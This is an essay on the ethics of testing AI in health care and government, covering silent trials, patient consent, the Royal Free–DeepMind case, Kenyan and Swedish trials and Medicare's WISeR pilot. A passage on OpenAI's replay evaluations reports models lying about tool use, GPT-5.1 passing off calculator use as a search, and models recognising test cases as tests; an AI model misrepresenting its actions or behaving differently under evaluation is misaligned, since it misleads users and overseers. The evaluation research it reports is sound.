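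Some illnesses leave time to do more. A patient who deteriorates on a ward may have only hours, but a disease that a radiologist missed on a chest X-ray may still be treatable months later. In the British trial, analysts reviewed the system's outputs afterwards, using anonymized data. Anonymizing protects patients' privacy, but if nobody can trace a result back to the patient, an analyst who finds a probable tumor can't warn anyone. Hospitals that test AI on slow diseases should let someone outside the research team hold the key that links results to names. There is also time to help Adler, since a wrongful refusal can be reversed. If the silent system found the surgeon's letter that her caseworker overlooked, the agency should reopen her claim.

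The uncertainty that justifies the silence doesn't last, so before the trial starts the hospital needs to fix a rule for ending the silence. It could appoint a monitor who sees the results while the ward staff do not. After the first 50 deteriorations, staff might have missed 15 patients and the system might have flagged 7 of them. By the usual 95 percent standard, its true catch rate could then be anywhere from 21 to 73 percent, which is too wide a range to act on. If it has flagged 30 of 60 by the end of the year, the range narrows to between 37 and 63 percent. A reasonable rule might end the silence halfway through if the system has flagged at least 12 of the first 30 missed patients, with no more than ten alarms for each. In the example with 300 alarms, the system would probably pass, and staff would see its alarms in a new, open trial before the other 15 patients deteriorated. The rule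 should also end the trial if the system is plainly useless, because the hospital then has no reason to keep giving it patients' records.

A hospital may want to hide a system's output again after finding that the system works. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why. When doctors act on a risk score, they treat the patients at highest risk, and many of those patients stay well. If engineers then update the model on those records, it will underestimate the risk to similar patients. One remedy is to set aside a random group of patients, the hold-out set, whose scores no doctor sees.

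The defense of silence is much weaker when the hospital withholds a score it believes would help. Chislett and colleagues think withholding could be acceptable without consent for a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the coming year, since a family doctor has plenty of other information and time. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, they consider it a gross violation of research ethics even if patients agree. Their argument depends on the scores being accurate, but Kwong and colleagues cite the sepsis model as a warning about premature adoption because outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Whether withholding a score harms anyone depends on how accurate it is, and a silent trial before adoption is one of the safest ways to find out.

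### Royal Free and DeepMind

A patient whose treatment stays the same may still object to where their records went. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began sending identifiable patient records to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when a blood test suggests a sudden kidney injury. The app used a standard National Health Service formula rather than machine learning, but like an AI system, it needed testing on real data, and the hospitals and DeepMind used the records of about 1.6 million people. In April 2016 New Scientist revealed how much patient data the agreement covered, including details of HIV infections, overdoses and abortions.

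The Royal Free argued that it had patients' implied consent, which British hospitals rely on every day. Patients don't sign a form before a doctor sends their blood to a laboratory, because they expect the people treating them to share what they need. Fiona Caldicott, the government's adviser on patient confidentiality, answered that the Royal Free had transferred the records to test an app, not to treat the patients, and that patients would not have expected this.

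In July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. She found that the hospitals had told patients too little and had used a disproportionate number of records to test the app. Someone who had come to the emergency room years earlier would not expect a technology company to receive their file for this purpose. She required the Royal Free to find a proper legal basis for the work, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit, but she did not fine it or order it to stop using Streams. DeepMind admitted that it had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted and had neglected patients and the public.

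Expectations mattered because the hospitals were relying on implied consent. The only evidence for such consent is that people would have expected the use and did not object. A public notice helps to create that evidence, which secrecy destroys. The case also gives trial organizers a reason to keep data in-house and use less of it. The kidney software in Toronto ran on the hospital's own computers and sent nothing over the internet, so the families had much less to be surprised by.

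### New models on old conversations

AI companies can run silent trials on a larger scale because they store their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how the company does this. Software removes the old model's last answer from a stored ChatGPT conversation and has an unreleased model write a new one, which the user never sees. Other AI models grade the new answer for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool, and OpenAI estimates how often each kind would occur after release.

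OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that when the rate of a bad behavior changed substantially between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times out of 13. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it 7 times out of 13. The replays would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But they underestimated the rate of the same behavior in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

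Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that models rarely recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all traditional test cases as tests, but only about 5 percent of replayed conversations, the same share as in real use.

For users, a replay is far safer than an A/B test. If the new model writes a flattering reply to someone about to quit their job, only a grading program reads it. A replay can't replace every other test, because it covers a single answer and would miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. It also misses behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000.

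OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from people whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. This setting is on by default for personal accounts. Users who turned it off were left out of the replays but could still be included in A/B tests, which could affect them far more. Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and everything sent through the API. Software removed names and other identifying details before the replays.

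Users who left the setting on had more warning than the Royal Free's patients. Someone who knows that a company may use their chats to improve its models shouldn't be shocked that it tests models on them. But many people never look at a default setting, and OpenAI published its description of the method about three months after the last of these conversations. One sentence beside the switch, saying that unreleased models may answer stored chats, would give users most of the notice they lacked. It would not reach the other people whom users write about. A woman whose brother pastes in her messages to ask for advice has no setting that controls how they are used.

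OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors explicitly agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. OpenAI worried that people would not volunteer their more sensitive chats, which could explain some of the difference. But the WildChat conversations were also years older and involved much weaker models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from consent. A company could find out by asking some of its current users to volunteer their conversations.

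Replays are riskier when the model can act. A programming agent may edit files or send requests to other computers, so an unreleased model could do real damage even in a trial meant to be silent. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, it had another model imitate the tools' responses, with read-only access to outside services. A test of an agent on real cases needs similar safeguards to count as silent.

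Companies also study stored conversations without running a new model on them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 Claude conversations for researchers at Stanford, another 250,000 or so for researchers at Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code sessions for METR, which evaluates AI models. The Claude Code sessions came from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that its analysis tool extracts general patterns and leaves out private details. The pilot studied how people use models and did not test a new one, though METR's sample covered the periods before and after a model release so that it could compare use.

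The vendor of the disability system could replay old claims in the same way, but Adler has no account with the vendor and no setting to switch off. Unless the agency tells claimants that it keeps their files for testing and lets them refuse, she has less control over the use of her medical history than ChatGPT users have over the use of their chats.

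## What are patients told when AI is trialed in their care?

Once a hospital ends a silent trial and starts showing the AI system's output to staff, the system can affect patients' care. An alert may lead to a test that a patient badly needs, or to an unnecessary one. Researchers have run several large trials in which staff saw the output since 2021, and how much they told patients varied widely, even between two studies of the same tool.

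### One tool, two consent procedures

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must read and acknowledge a red one before continuing. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. The officer said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool.

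From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. Doctors who didn't know which visits involved the tool reviewed a sample of the records. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of those officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other officers' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

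Penda did not ask patients to consent to this specific study. The researchers used the records of everyone who had signed the clinics' general consent form, which they say covers follow-up phone calls and research on records without names. The ethics board required nothing more, partly because the study did not change the care patients would have received in the rollout anyway. But the officers gave written consent to a survey about their satisfaction with the tool.

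In 22 percent of eligible visits, the patient had not agreed to the general form. The researchers left those visits out of the analysis, which protected the patients' records. But Penda assigned the tool to officers rather than to patients, so a patient who refused to sign could still get treatment influenced by its advice. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticizes "front-door consent," the long forms that patients must accept to be seen. Penda's form was better in this respect, because patients could refuse it and still get care.

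A second study began on April 22, four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial of almost the same tool in 16 Penda clinics. This time, research assistants spoke to patients before the consultation, told them that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, and asked for written consent. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3 percent) declined. Those who agreed did not learn whether their own clinician had the tool.

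The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The tool improved officers' notes and the treatment plans recorded in them. Reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

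The same ethics board approved both studies. A patient who came in on April 18 and another who came in on April 22 could have seen the same officer using the same software, but only the second would have received an explanation and a choice. Penda classed the first study as quality improvement, although the risk to patients had not risen in those four days. If anything, Penda knew less about the tool during the first study. Its main safety evidence before that rollout was an audit of 100 cases handled with an earlier version. Reviewers could score 99 of them and found no harmful advice, but with a sample that small, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as about 3 percent.

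Asking for consent had drawbacks. The second trial needed research assistants in every clinic, and it excluded people who were too impaired to consent or needed emergency care. It therefore provides little evidence about some of the patients for whom a mistake, or a good warning, would matter most.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers running the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden informed all participants but did not ask them to sign anything. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms for the radiologists. About 92 percent of the women in this group had one radiologist instead of two, so they lost the safeguard of a second reading.

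*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that women were told about the trial in their screening invitation and text message reminders, with a link to more detail. Women could opt out at the visit and get the usual two readers. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Of the 80,160 women who came, 127 (about one in 630) opted out.

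The low figure doesn't prove that the other women approved, since many people skim an appointment letter for the date and address. But the women who objected lost nothing by refusing, and the notice cost little because the clinics were already writing to everyone.

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 244 cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings than those without it, who found 203. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. Cancers were found between screenings in 1.55 women per thousand in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, and many of these cancers had presumably been missed at screening. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. When the invitations went out, nobody knew the results would be good. The researchers had been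 worried enough about single reading to set a minimum of three detected cancers per thousand women, below which they could have stopped the trial.

### Patients who are not told

A team at the University of Pennsylvania tested an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die within six months. It flagged those patients to their doctors to prompt conversations about what the patients wanted near the end of life. In the Petrie-Flom Center podcast episode *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, the oncologist Ravi Parikh, who led the research, said the rate of these conversations more than quadrupled in a randomized trial. Parikh doubts that such a tool requires informed consent. He says doctors treat its output as one fact among many, like an X-ray or a blood test, and that the uncertainty in a prediction is very hard to explain to a patient.

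Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate with heart failure, disagreed. If she found out afterwards that doctors had used AI in her case, she would ask why they had not thought it appropriate to tell her. Parikh is surely right that a doctor should not open a conversation by reading out a computer's estimate of the patient's chance of dying. But the hospital could tell patients that it is testing software that suggests when to have such conversations, without telling them their own scores.

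Patients who sign a consent form may not learn much either. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined 114 consent forms from AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. In 58 percent, the trial researchers did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for, and in 18 percent they listed no risks. Only 14 percent of the forms were both short enough to read in ten minutes and written at a level that most American adults could follow. The forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

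A person who agrees to a trial without learning what the AI does in it has hardly given informed consent. A Swedish woman who read her text message and followed the link may have known more than many people who signed consent forms. Some omissions matter less, since patients have little use for knowing that a system is a convolutional neural network. The forms on the registry may also differ from the ones patients signed.

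### Must doctors mention AI in ordinary care?

American law doesn't seem to require doctors to tell patients about every use of AI, so whether to tell them about a trial is a separate question. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate, rather than monitoring the tumor, because an AI system suggested it. The doctor explains the surgery and its risks but never mentions the system. Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, concludes that courts would generally not hold the doctor liable for that omission.

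According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, some American jurisdictions require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Even the second standard doesn't cover everything behind a doctor's advice, since nobody expects doctors to list the lectures, journal articles and past patients they draw on. Cohen thinks the law might require more disclosure if the patient asks about AI, if the system is unusually opaque, if it has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. But patients may not ask about a tool they don't suspect is there, as *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that an Italian statute requires disclosure whenever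 AI is used in a patient's care.

Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues come close to Cohen's conclusion on ethical grounds in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*. They think a doctor need not mention software that checks for drug interactions, any more than other hospital equipment. They require specific consent in two main situations. The first is when the AI makes the decision, such as setting the dose of an anesthetic, because patients expect a doctor to do that. The second is when the hospital sends patients' data to an outside company, which would raise data protection concerns with any software.

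It can be hard to tell whether a tool is supporting a decision or making it. Penda's officers were always free to overrule AI Consult. But during the first study, managers tracked how often each officer left a red alert unresolved, coached those who did it often, and showed officers how they ranked against their colleagues. This was a sensible way to get busy people to read warnings, but it also made disagreeing with the software more awkward. The second trial added no such incentives, and officers fully followed the tool's advice in about a fifth of the red alerts reviewers examined.

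*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent itself renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors checking its decisions only at first. Patients use the service only if they request it, a choice most patients don't have when AI advises their doctor.

Mello, Char and Xu offer hospitals a framework, rather than a single rule, for deciding what to tell patients about AI tools that a human oversees. They start from the legal principle that doctors must disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, they cite surveys in which 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

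These figures are evidence that AI matters to patients, but not that it matters equally in every use. If a pharmacist checks each drug-interaction warning, a patient told about the software has nothing to decide, but a man who learns that software recommended removing his prostate has a good reason to get a second opinion. A hospital should give disclosure more weight when a mistake could do serious harm and when patients could act on the information.

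Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher in Copenhagen, thinks doctors have no such duty, at least for software that only advises them. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects four arguments for it:

- **Risk.** Medical AI can be biased or fail in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix such a system or stop using it, rather than ask patients to accept the danger. Doctors have biases too, and nobody makes them disclose those.
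- **Rights.** Some philosophers think patients have a right to refuse AI because they have rational worries about where it will lead society. Hatherley answers that patients have rational worries about much of modern medicine, including how insurers manage it, and cannot refuse all of it.
- **Materiality.** Many patients might decide differently if they knew about the AI. But in a homophobic society, many might also decide differently if they knew their doctor was gay, and that would not oblige the doctor to tell them.
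- **Autonomy.** A system may favor a longer life over a more comfortable one, against the patient's own wishes. So may a textbook, Hatherley says, and a good doctor discusses the options with the patient either way.

Hatherley also warns that disclosure could make patients less safe. A hospital that has told patients about a bad system may consider its duty done, and may use the notice to avoid blame when the system harms someone.

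### What a trial adds

Hatherley's replies are persuasive for a system that has already proved itself, but most of them don't apply to a live trial. Hatherley answers the argument from risk by saying that hospitals should establish a system's reliability before relying on it, but a trial is often how they establish it. When the Swedish clinics replaced a second radiologist with software, they could not have told women that the danger had already been dealt with. On materiality, Hatherley calls it irrational to avoid algorithms that outperform people, but during a trial nobody knows whether this one does. A patient who would rather not be among the first to try it is being cautious, which is very different from being prejudiced against a gay doctor.

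Several people who see little need to mention AI in ordinary care make an exception for research. Shaw and colleagues write that doctors should "of course" seek consent when AI is not yet validated. Nicolas Terry, a law professor who doubts that courts will make doctors disclose much about AI, told the Petrie-Flom Center that truly experimental use is a clear exception, and that hospitals would quickly settle lawsuits over it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, also finds that doctors may have to disclose more while a system is experimental or in transition.

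Perni, Lehmann and Bitterman (2023) argue that patients should be told even when an ethics board has waived consent. They accept that many AI trials qualify for a waiver, but they think boards can't yet judge well whether a trial's risk is minimal, because nobody fully understands how software advice changes doctors' behavior or how gaps in a system's data will affect particular patients. Mass General, where the group works, adds that disclosure lets patients keep some control over who or what makes decisions about their care.

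Their argument is strong. A board may reasonably waive signed consent from 100,000 women because the forms would cost too much for the protection they offer, but that doesn't justify leaving the trial out of a letter the women are getting anyway. Hospitals therefore have a duty to tell patients when a tool is on trial, even if doctors could use it without telling them once it was established. The duty exists because there is still uncertainty about the tool, and the hospital is using the patient's case partly to resolve it.

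Patients don't need to know every detail of a trial's design. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* reports that ethicists disagree about whether patients must be told that treatments are assigned at random. Some say randomization adds no risk if neither treatment is known to be better. Others answer that it takes away the doctor's judgment about what suits each patient. That loss was small in Sweden, where a computer assigned each examination after the images had been taken, because doctors don't normally choose how many colleagues read them. A short notice could leave out the random assignment, but it should explain that software may replace the second reader and that nobody yet knows whether this is as safe.

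Hatherley's warning about false reassurance still applies to trials. The Swedish notice was acceptable partly because the researchers had set a minimum detection rate. In the second Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Patients can't monitor a trial themselves, so someone else needs to, even when they have agreed to take part.

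If a trial goes well, the added duty to tell patients about AI use should lapse. Shaw and colleagues suggest that hospitals may one day have to tell patients when they are not using AI that would improve their care, and the final Swedish results make that more likely for breast screening. But the first duty can return when the software changes. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a benchmark for one moment because performance depends on the model version.

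### Do patients owe their cases to medical progress?

The bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues have argued that some research can go ahead without consent because patients have some duty to contribute to medical knowledge, at least when contributing burdens them little. Their reasoning is that patients today benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, some of whom took risks to help them learn. In what Faden's group calls a learning health care system, hospitals would continuously study the care they give, and patients would contribute as a normal part of being treated.

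BioEdge's *Rethinking informed consent* reports that under the group's framework, researchers may proceed without explicit consent if asking would be impracticable and the study has "no or only minor effects on important patient interests." The group's example is a randomized trial of two widely used treatments for high blood pressure, where each patient gets a treatment they might have received anyway.

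A first trial of an AI tool doesn't fit that description. Replacing a second radiologist with software could have led to missed cancers, which is not a minor effect. The argument works better when a hospital compares two versions of a tool that have both done well in earlier trials.

The argument can hold even if a company stands to profit, because companies also profit from blood pressure drugs. It matters more whether other patients benefit from the knowledge. The Swedish researchers published their results and are keeping the mammograms to test updated software. OpenAI funded the first Penda study and took part in the analysis, but the results are public, and so is the second trial's disappointing finding on treatment failure. A vendor that tests its software on patients and hides the failures has a much weaker case, because it asks patients to contribute to medicine in return for the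 care they receive, then withholds what it learned.

People may also owe different amounts to past research. Most of Penda's clinics are in low- and middle-income neighborhoods, and Agweyu and colleagues note that the data used to train language models come largely from health systems in rich countries. People who have received less from past research owe less. They may gain more than others from a trial in their own clinic, but that is a reason to invite them to take part, which requires telling them about the trial.

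Even if patients had a duty to contribute, it would not justify secrecy, just as a government's power to change a benefit procedure does not justify changing it in secret. It is also hard to argue that refusals would ruin these trials, since 97 percent of eligible patients in Nairobi agreed after an explanation and more than 99.8 percent in Sweden stayed in the trial. Hospitals that cannot afford research assistants in every clinic can usually still add a few lines about the trial to the appointment letter.

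## What happens when people cannot leave a government pilot?

Women in the Swedish breast screening trial could opt out of AI and get the usual two radiologists. People in a government pilot often cannot opt out, because a single agency pays for their treatment or decides their claim. Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, it has been testing whether private companies can use AI to help decide which treatments it should pay for. The pilot runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and patients there cannot opt out.

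### From a doctor's request to a decision

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the pilot WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It applies to 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. CMS left out emergency care and treatments it thought would be dangerous to delay. Before the pilot, traditional Medicare rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient.

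Suppose a doctor in Oklahoma wants to give a patient a spinal injection. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), the doctor sends the patient's records to the technology company that CMS has chosen for the region, either directly or through the contractor that normally pays Medicare's bills there. The company checks the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Its software may approve the request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company refuses. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

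If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also give the injection anyway, but Medicare will then reject the bill. A doctor who never asks for approval is still part of the pilot, because the company reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

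The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that its voluntary models affect the rights only of those who choose to take part. The technology companies did apply to join. But in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, called doctors' participation "largely involuntary." Doctors can choose only whether the company reviews a treatment before or after they provide it, and patients don't even have that choice.

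A patient could avoid the review by paying the whole bill or traveling to a state outside the pilot. Switching to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, would probably make things worse, since those plans require approval for more treatments. CMS has planned a "gold card" that exempts doctors who get at least 90 percent of their requests approved, but this helps only patients whose doctors qualify.

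### How refusals earn money

Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of what it saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts that share at up to 20 percent, according to Courthouse News.

Suppose Medicare usually pays $2,000 for a treatment and the company's share of the saving is 20 percent. CMS first reduces the $2,000 by the proportion of such claims it would have refused anyway. If that is 3 percent, the saving is $1,940, and the company earns $388 for a refusal that stands. It earns nothing for an approval.

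CMS has tried to limit the temptation this creates. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same treatment within 120 days, and takes the money back if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. It also audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. But EFF found in the program's reporting guide that poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent, so the $388 would fall to $349 at worst. The company also earns the same whether a refusal stands because the treatment was useless or because a busy clinic gave up.

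The old system had the opposite fault, because doctors who are paid for each treatment earn more by doing more. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure people. CMS also cites an earlier prior-approval program for non-emergency ambulance rides, which reduced spending without a measurable rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This evidence is a good reason to test prior approval, but it doesn't show that paying reviewers out of the savings is safe.

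### What patients and doctors were told

CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), published in the government's official journal, announced the pilot six months before it began. Within weeks, the American Medical Association warned the agency that the payment scheme could lead to wrongful refusals. Public notice therefore served part of its purpose by giving organizations a chance to object on patients' behalf.

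*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. On a trip in February 2026, he learned unexpectedly that he now needed approval first, and he had to come back a month or so later. A letter or phone call from the clinic could have saved him five hours of driving.

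Under CMS's rules, the company must notify both doctor and patient of its decision. If it refuses because it considers the treatment unnecessary, a doctor who still plans to provide it must first warn the patient that Medicare is not expected to pay. This warning is about the bill, so a patient could read it carefully and still not know that AI had any part in the decision.

That seems to have happened to Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful narrowing of the spine. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports that the reviewers refused an injection that was part of his planned treatment. His doctors sent more documents and tried twice more, without success. Magnuson says he learned that AI was involved only at the third refusal.

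CMS would dispute that description. The agency promises in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that any recommendation to refuse will come from "an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine." If the company followed this rule, a clinician reviewed all three of Magnuson's refusals. But a clinician who starts from the software's suggestion may be inclined to agree with it, and Magnuson could not tell how much the clinician had contributed. The first refusal letter should have explained what the software did, who reviewed its output and which coverage rule the request failed to meet. Knowing the rule might also have helped his doctors send the right documents the second time.

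### Refusals and delays

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's performance comes from records that EFF sued CMS for in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of them in September, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes them. In the first three months, two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them. Virtix Health, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

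The number of refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. Some of the treatments were probably unnecessary, and some doctors may have sent incomplete records while learning the process. The delays are clearer evidence of failure, because CMS itself had set the three-day limit.

The companies had little time to prepare. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software. CMS would not postpone the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. But in March, doctors in Ohio complained that they were waiting weeks for answers, and several described patients crying in pain.

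*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that more than 800 further pages followed in October. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the companies in February and March. The table follows Hanson's account in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
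|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None in the released records |
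| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still closed after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

These letters show that individual notice failed in at least two states, though, as Hanson points out, they also show regulators doing their job and don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In Arizona, the decision letter was the patient's main protection, and nobody sent it for the first weeks of the pilot. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, staff reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they used to complete in about two.

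In the first study of the pilot's effects, published in October, Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the use of other targeted treatments by about 20 percent. The study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The pilot may be cutting unneeded care, as CMS intended, or saving money by leaving people in pain.

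### Benefit letters and police cameras in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, told the people in one of its pilots even less. The department gets about 25,000 letters and emails a day. From 2023 at the latest, it piloted an AI system called "white mail" that reads them and picks out people who may need help urgently. Citing documents it had obtained, The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department did not tell claimants about the system. Officials had concluded in a data protection assessment that the people writing the letters didn't need to know.

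Software that sorts a benefits office's mail by urgency doesn't decide anyone's claim, and finding a desperate letter in a day rather than weeks could do a lot of good. But moving some letters up the pile delays others. A claimant whose letter the software misjudges waits longer without knowing why, and can't ask a person to look at it sooner. People who write to the office about their health or their children have no other office to write to. An automatic reply could tell them that software sorts the mail and give a phone number for urgent cases.

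London's Metropolitan Police told people about its trials of live facial recognition, but the notice was hard to act on. In ten trials between 2016 and 2019, cameras scanned the faces of passersby and software compared them with a list of wanted people. Police put up signs and handed out leaflets, and before one trial they promised not to treat people as suspicious just for declining to be scanned. At an early 2019 trial in Romford, east London, a man covered his face as he passed the cameras. Officers stopped him and took his photograph, and after an argument they fined him £90 for disorderly behavior.

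Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent report in 2019. They could confirm only 8 of the system's 42 matches as correct. Officers stopped 22 people because of a match, and 14 of them were not the person on the list. The police preferred to count false matches as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. Both figures can be accurate, but the share of matches that are correct matters more to someone who has just been stopped.

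The officers' suspicion had some basis, since wanted people have the most reason to avoid the cameras. But if avoiding a trial draws police attention, walking past a sign is not evidence of consent. Someone who first sees the sign a few yards from the cameras can only walk on or turn around in front of the officers. Signs could work better farther away, where people can still take another street unnoticed.

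### What can stand in for consent?

Suppose the state adds a box to Ruth Adler's disability claim form that says "I agree that an AI system may read my file." If she leaves it blank, the agency won't process her claim. Adler will tick the box because she needs the money, so ticking it doesn't show that she accepts the system. The tick might also harm her, because the agency could cite it if she complains. The agency shouldn't ask for consent when she can't refuse. It should tell her plainly that she can't opt out, and protect her in other ways.

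Real consent lets people know what is happening and avoid a risk they don't want to take. It also forces the organizers to justify a trial to the people in it. Other measures can serve some of these purposes, but none of them lets a person refuse.

Notice on each decision comes first, because people can't use the other protections if they don't know they need them. Adler should get a letter with her claim form, and any refusal should state clearly what the AI system had recommended. The failures in Arizona and Washington suggest that before an agency lets the system affect anyone, it should also test whether the letters go out.

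The agency should also offer human review on request. WISeR requires a clinician to review every refusal. This is more generous in one way, because patients don't have to ask. But that clinician works for a company that earns money when refusals stand, and so does the clinician who discusses a resubmitted request with the doctor. A second reviewer should have no stake in the outcome and should read the file before seeing the software's recommendation.

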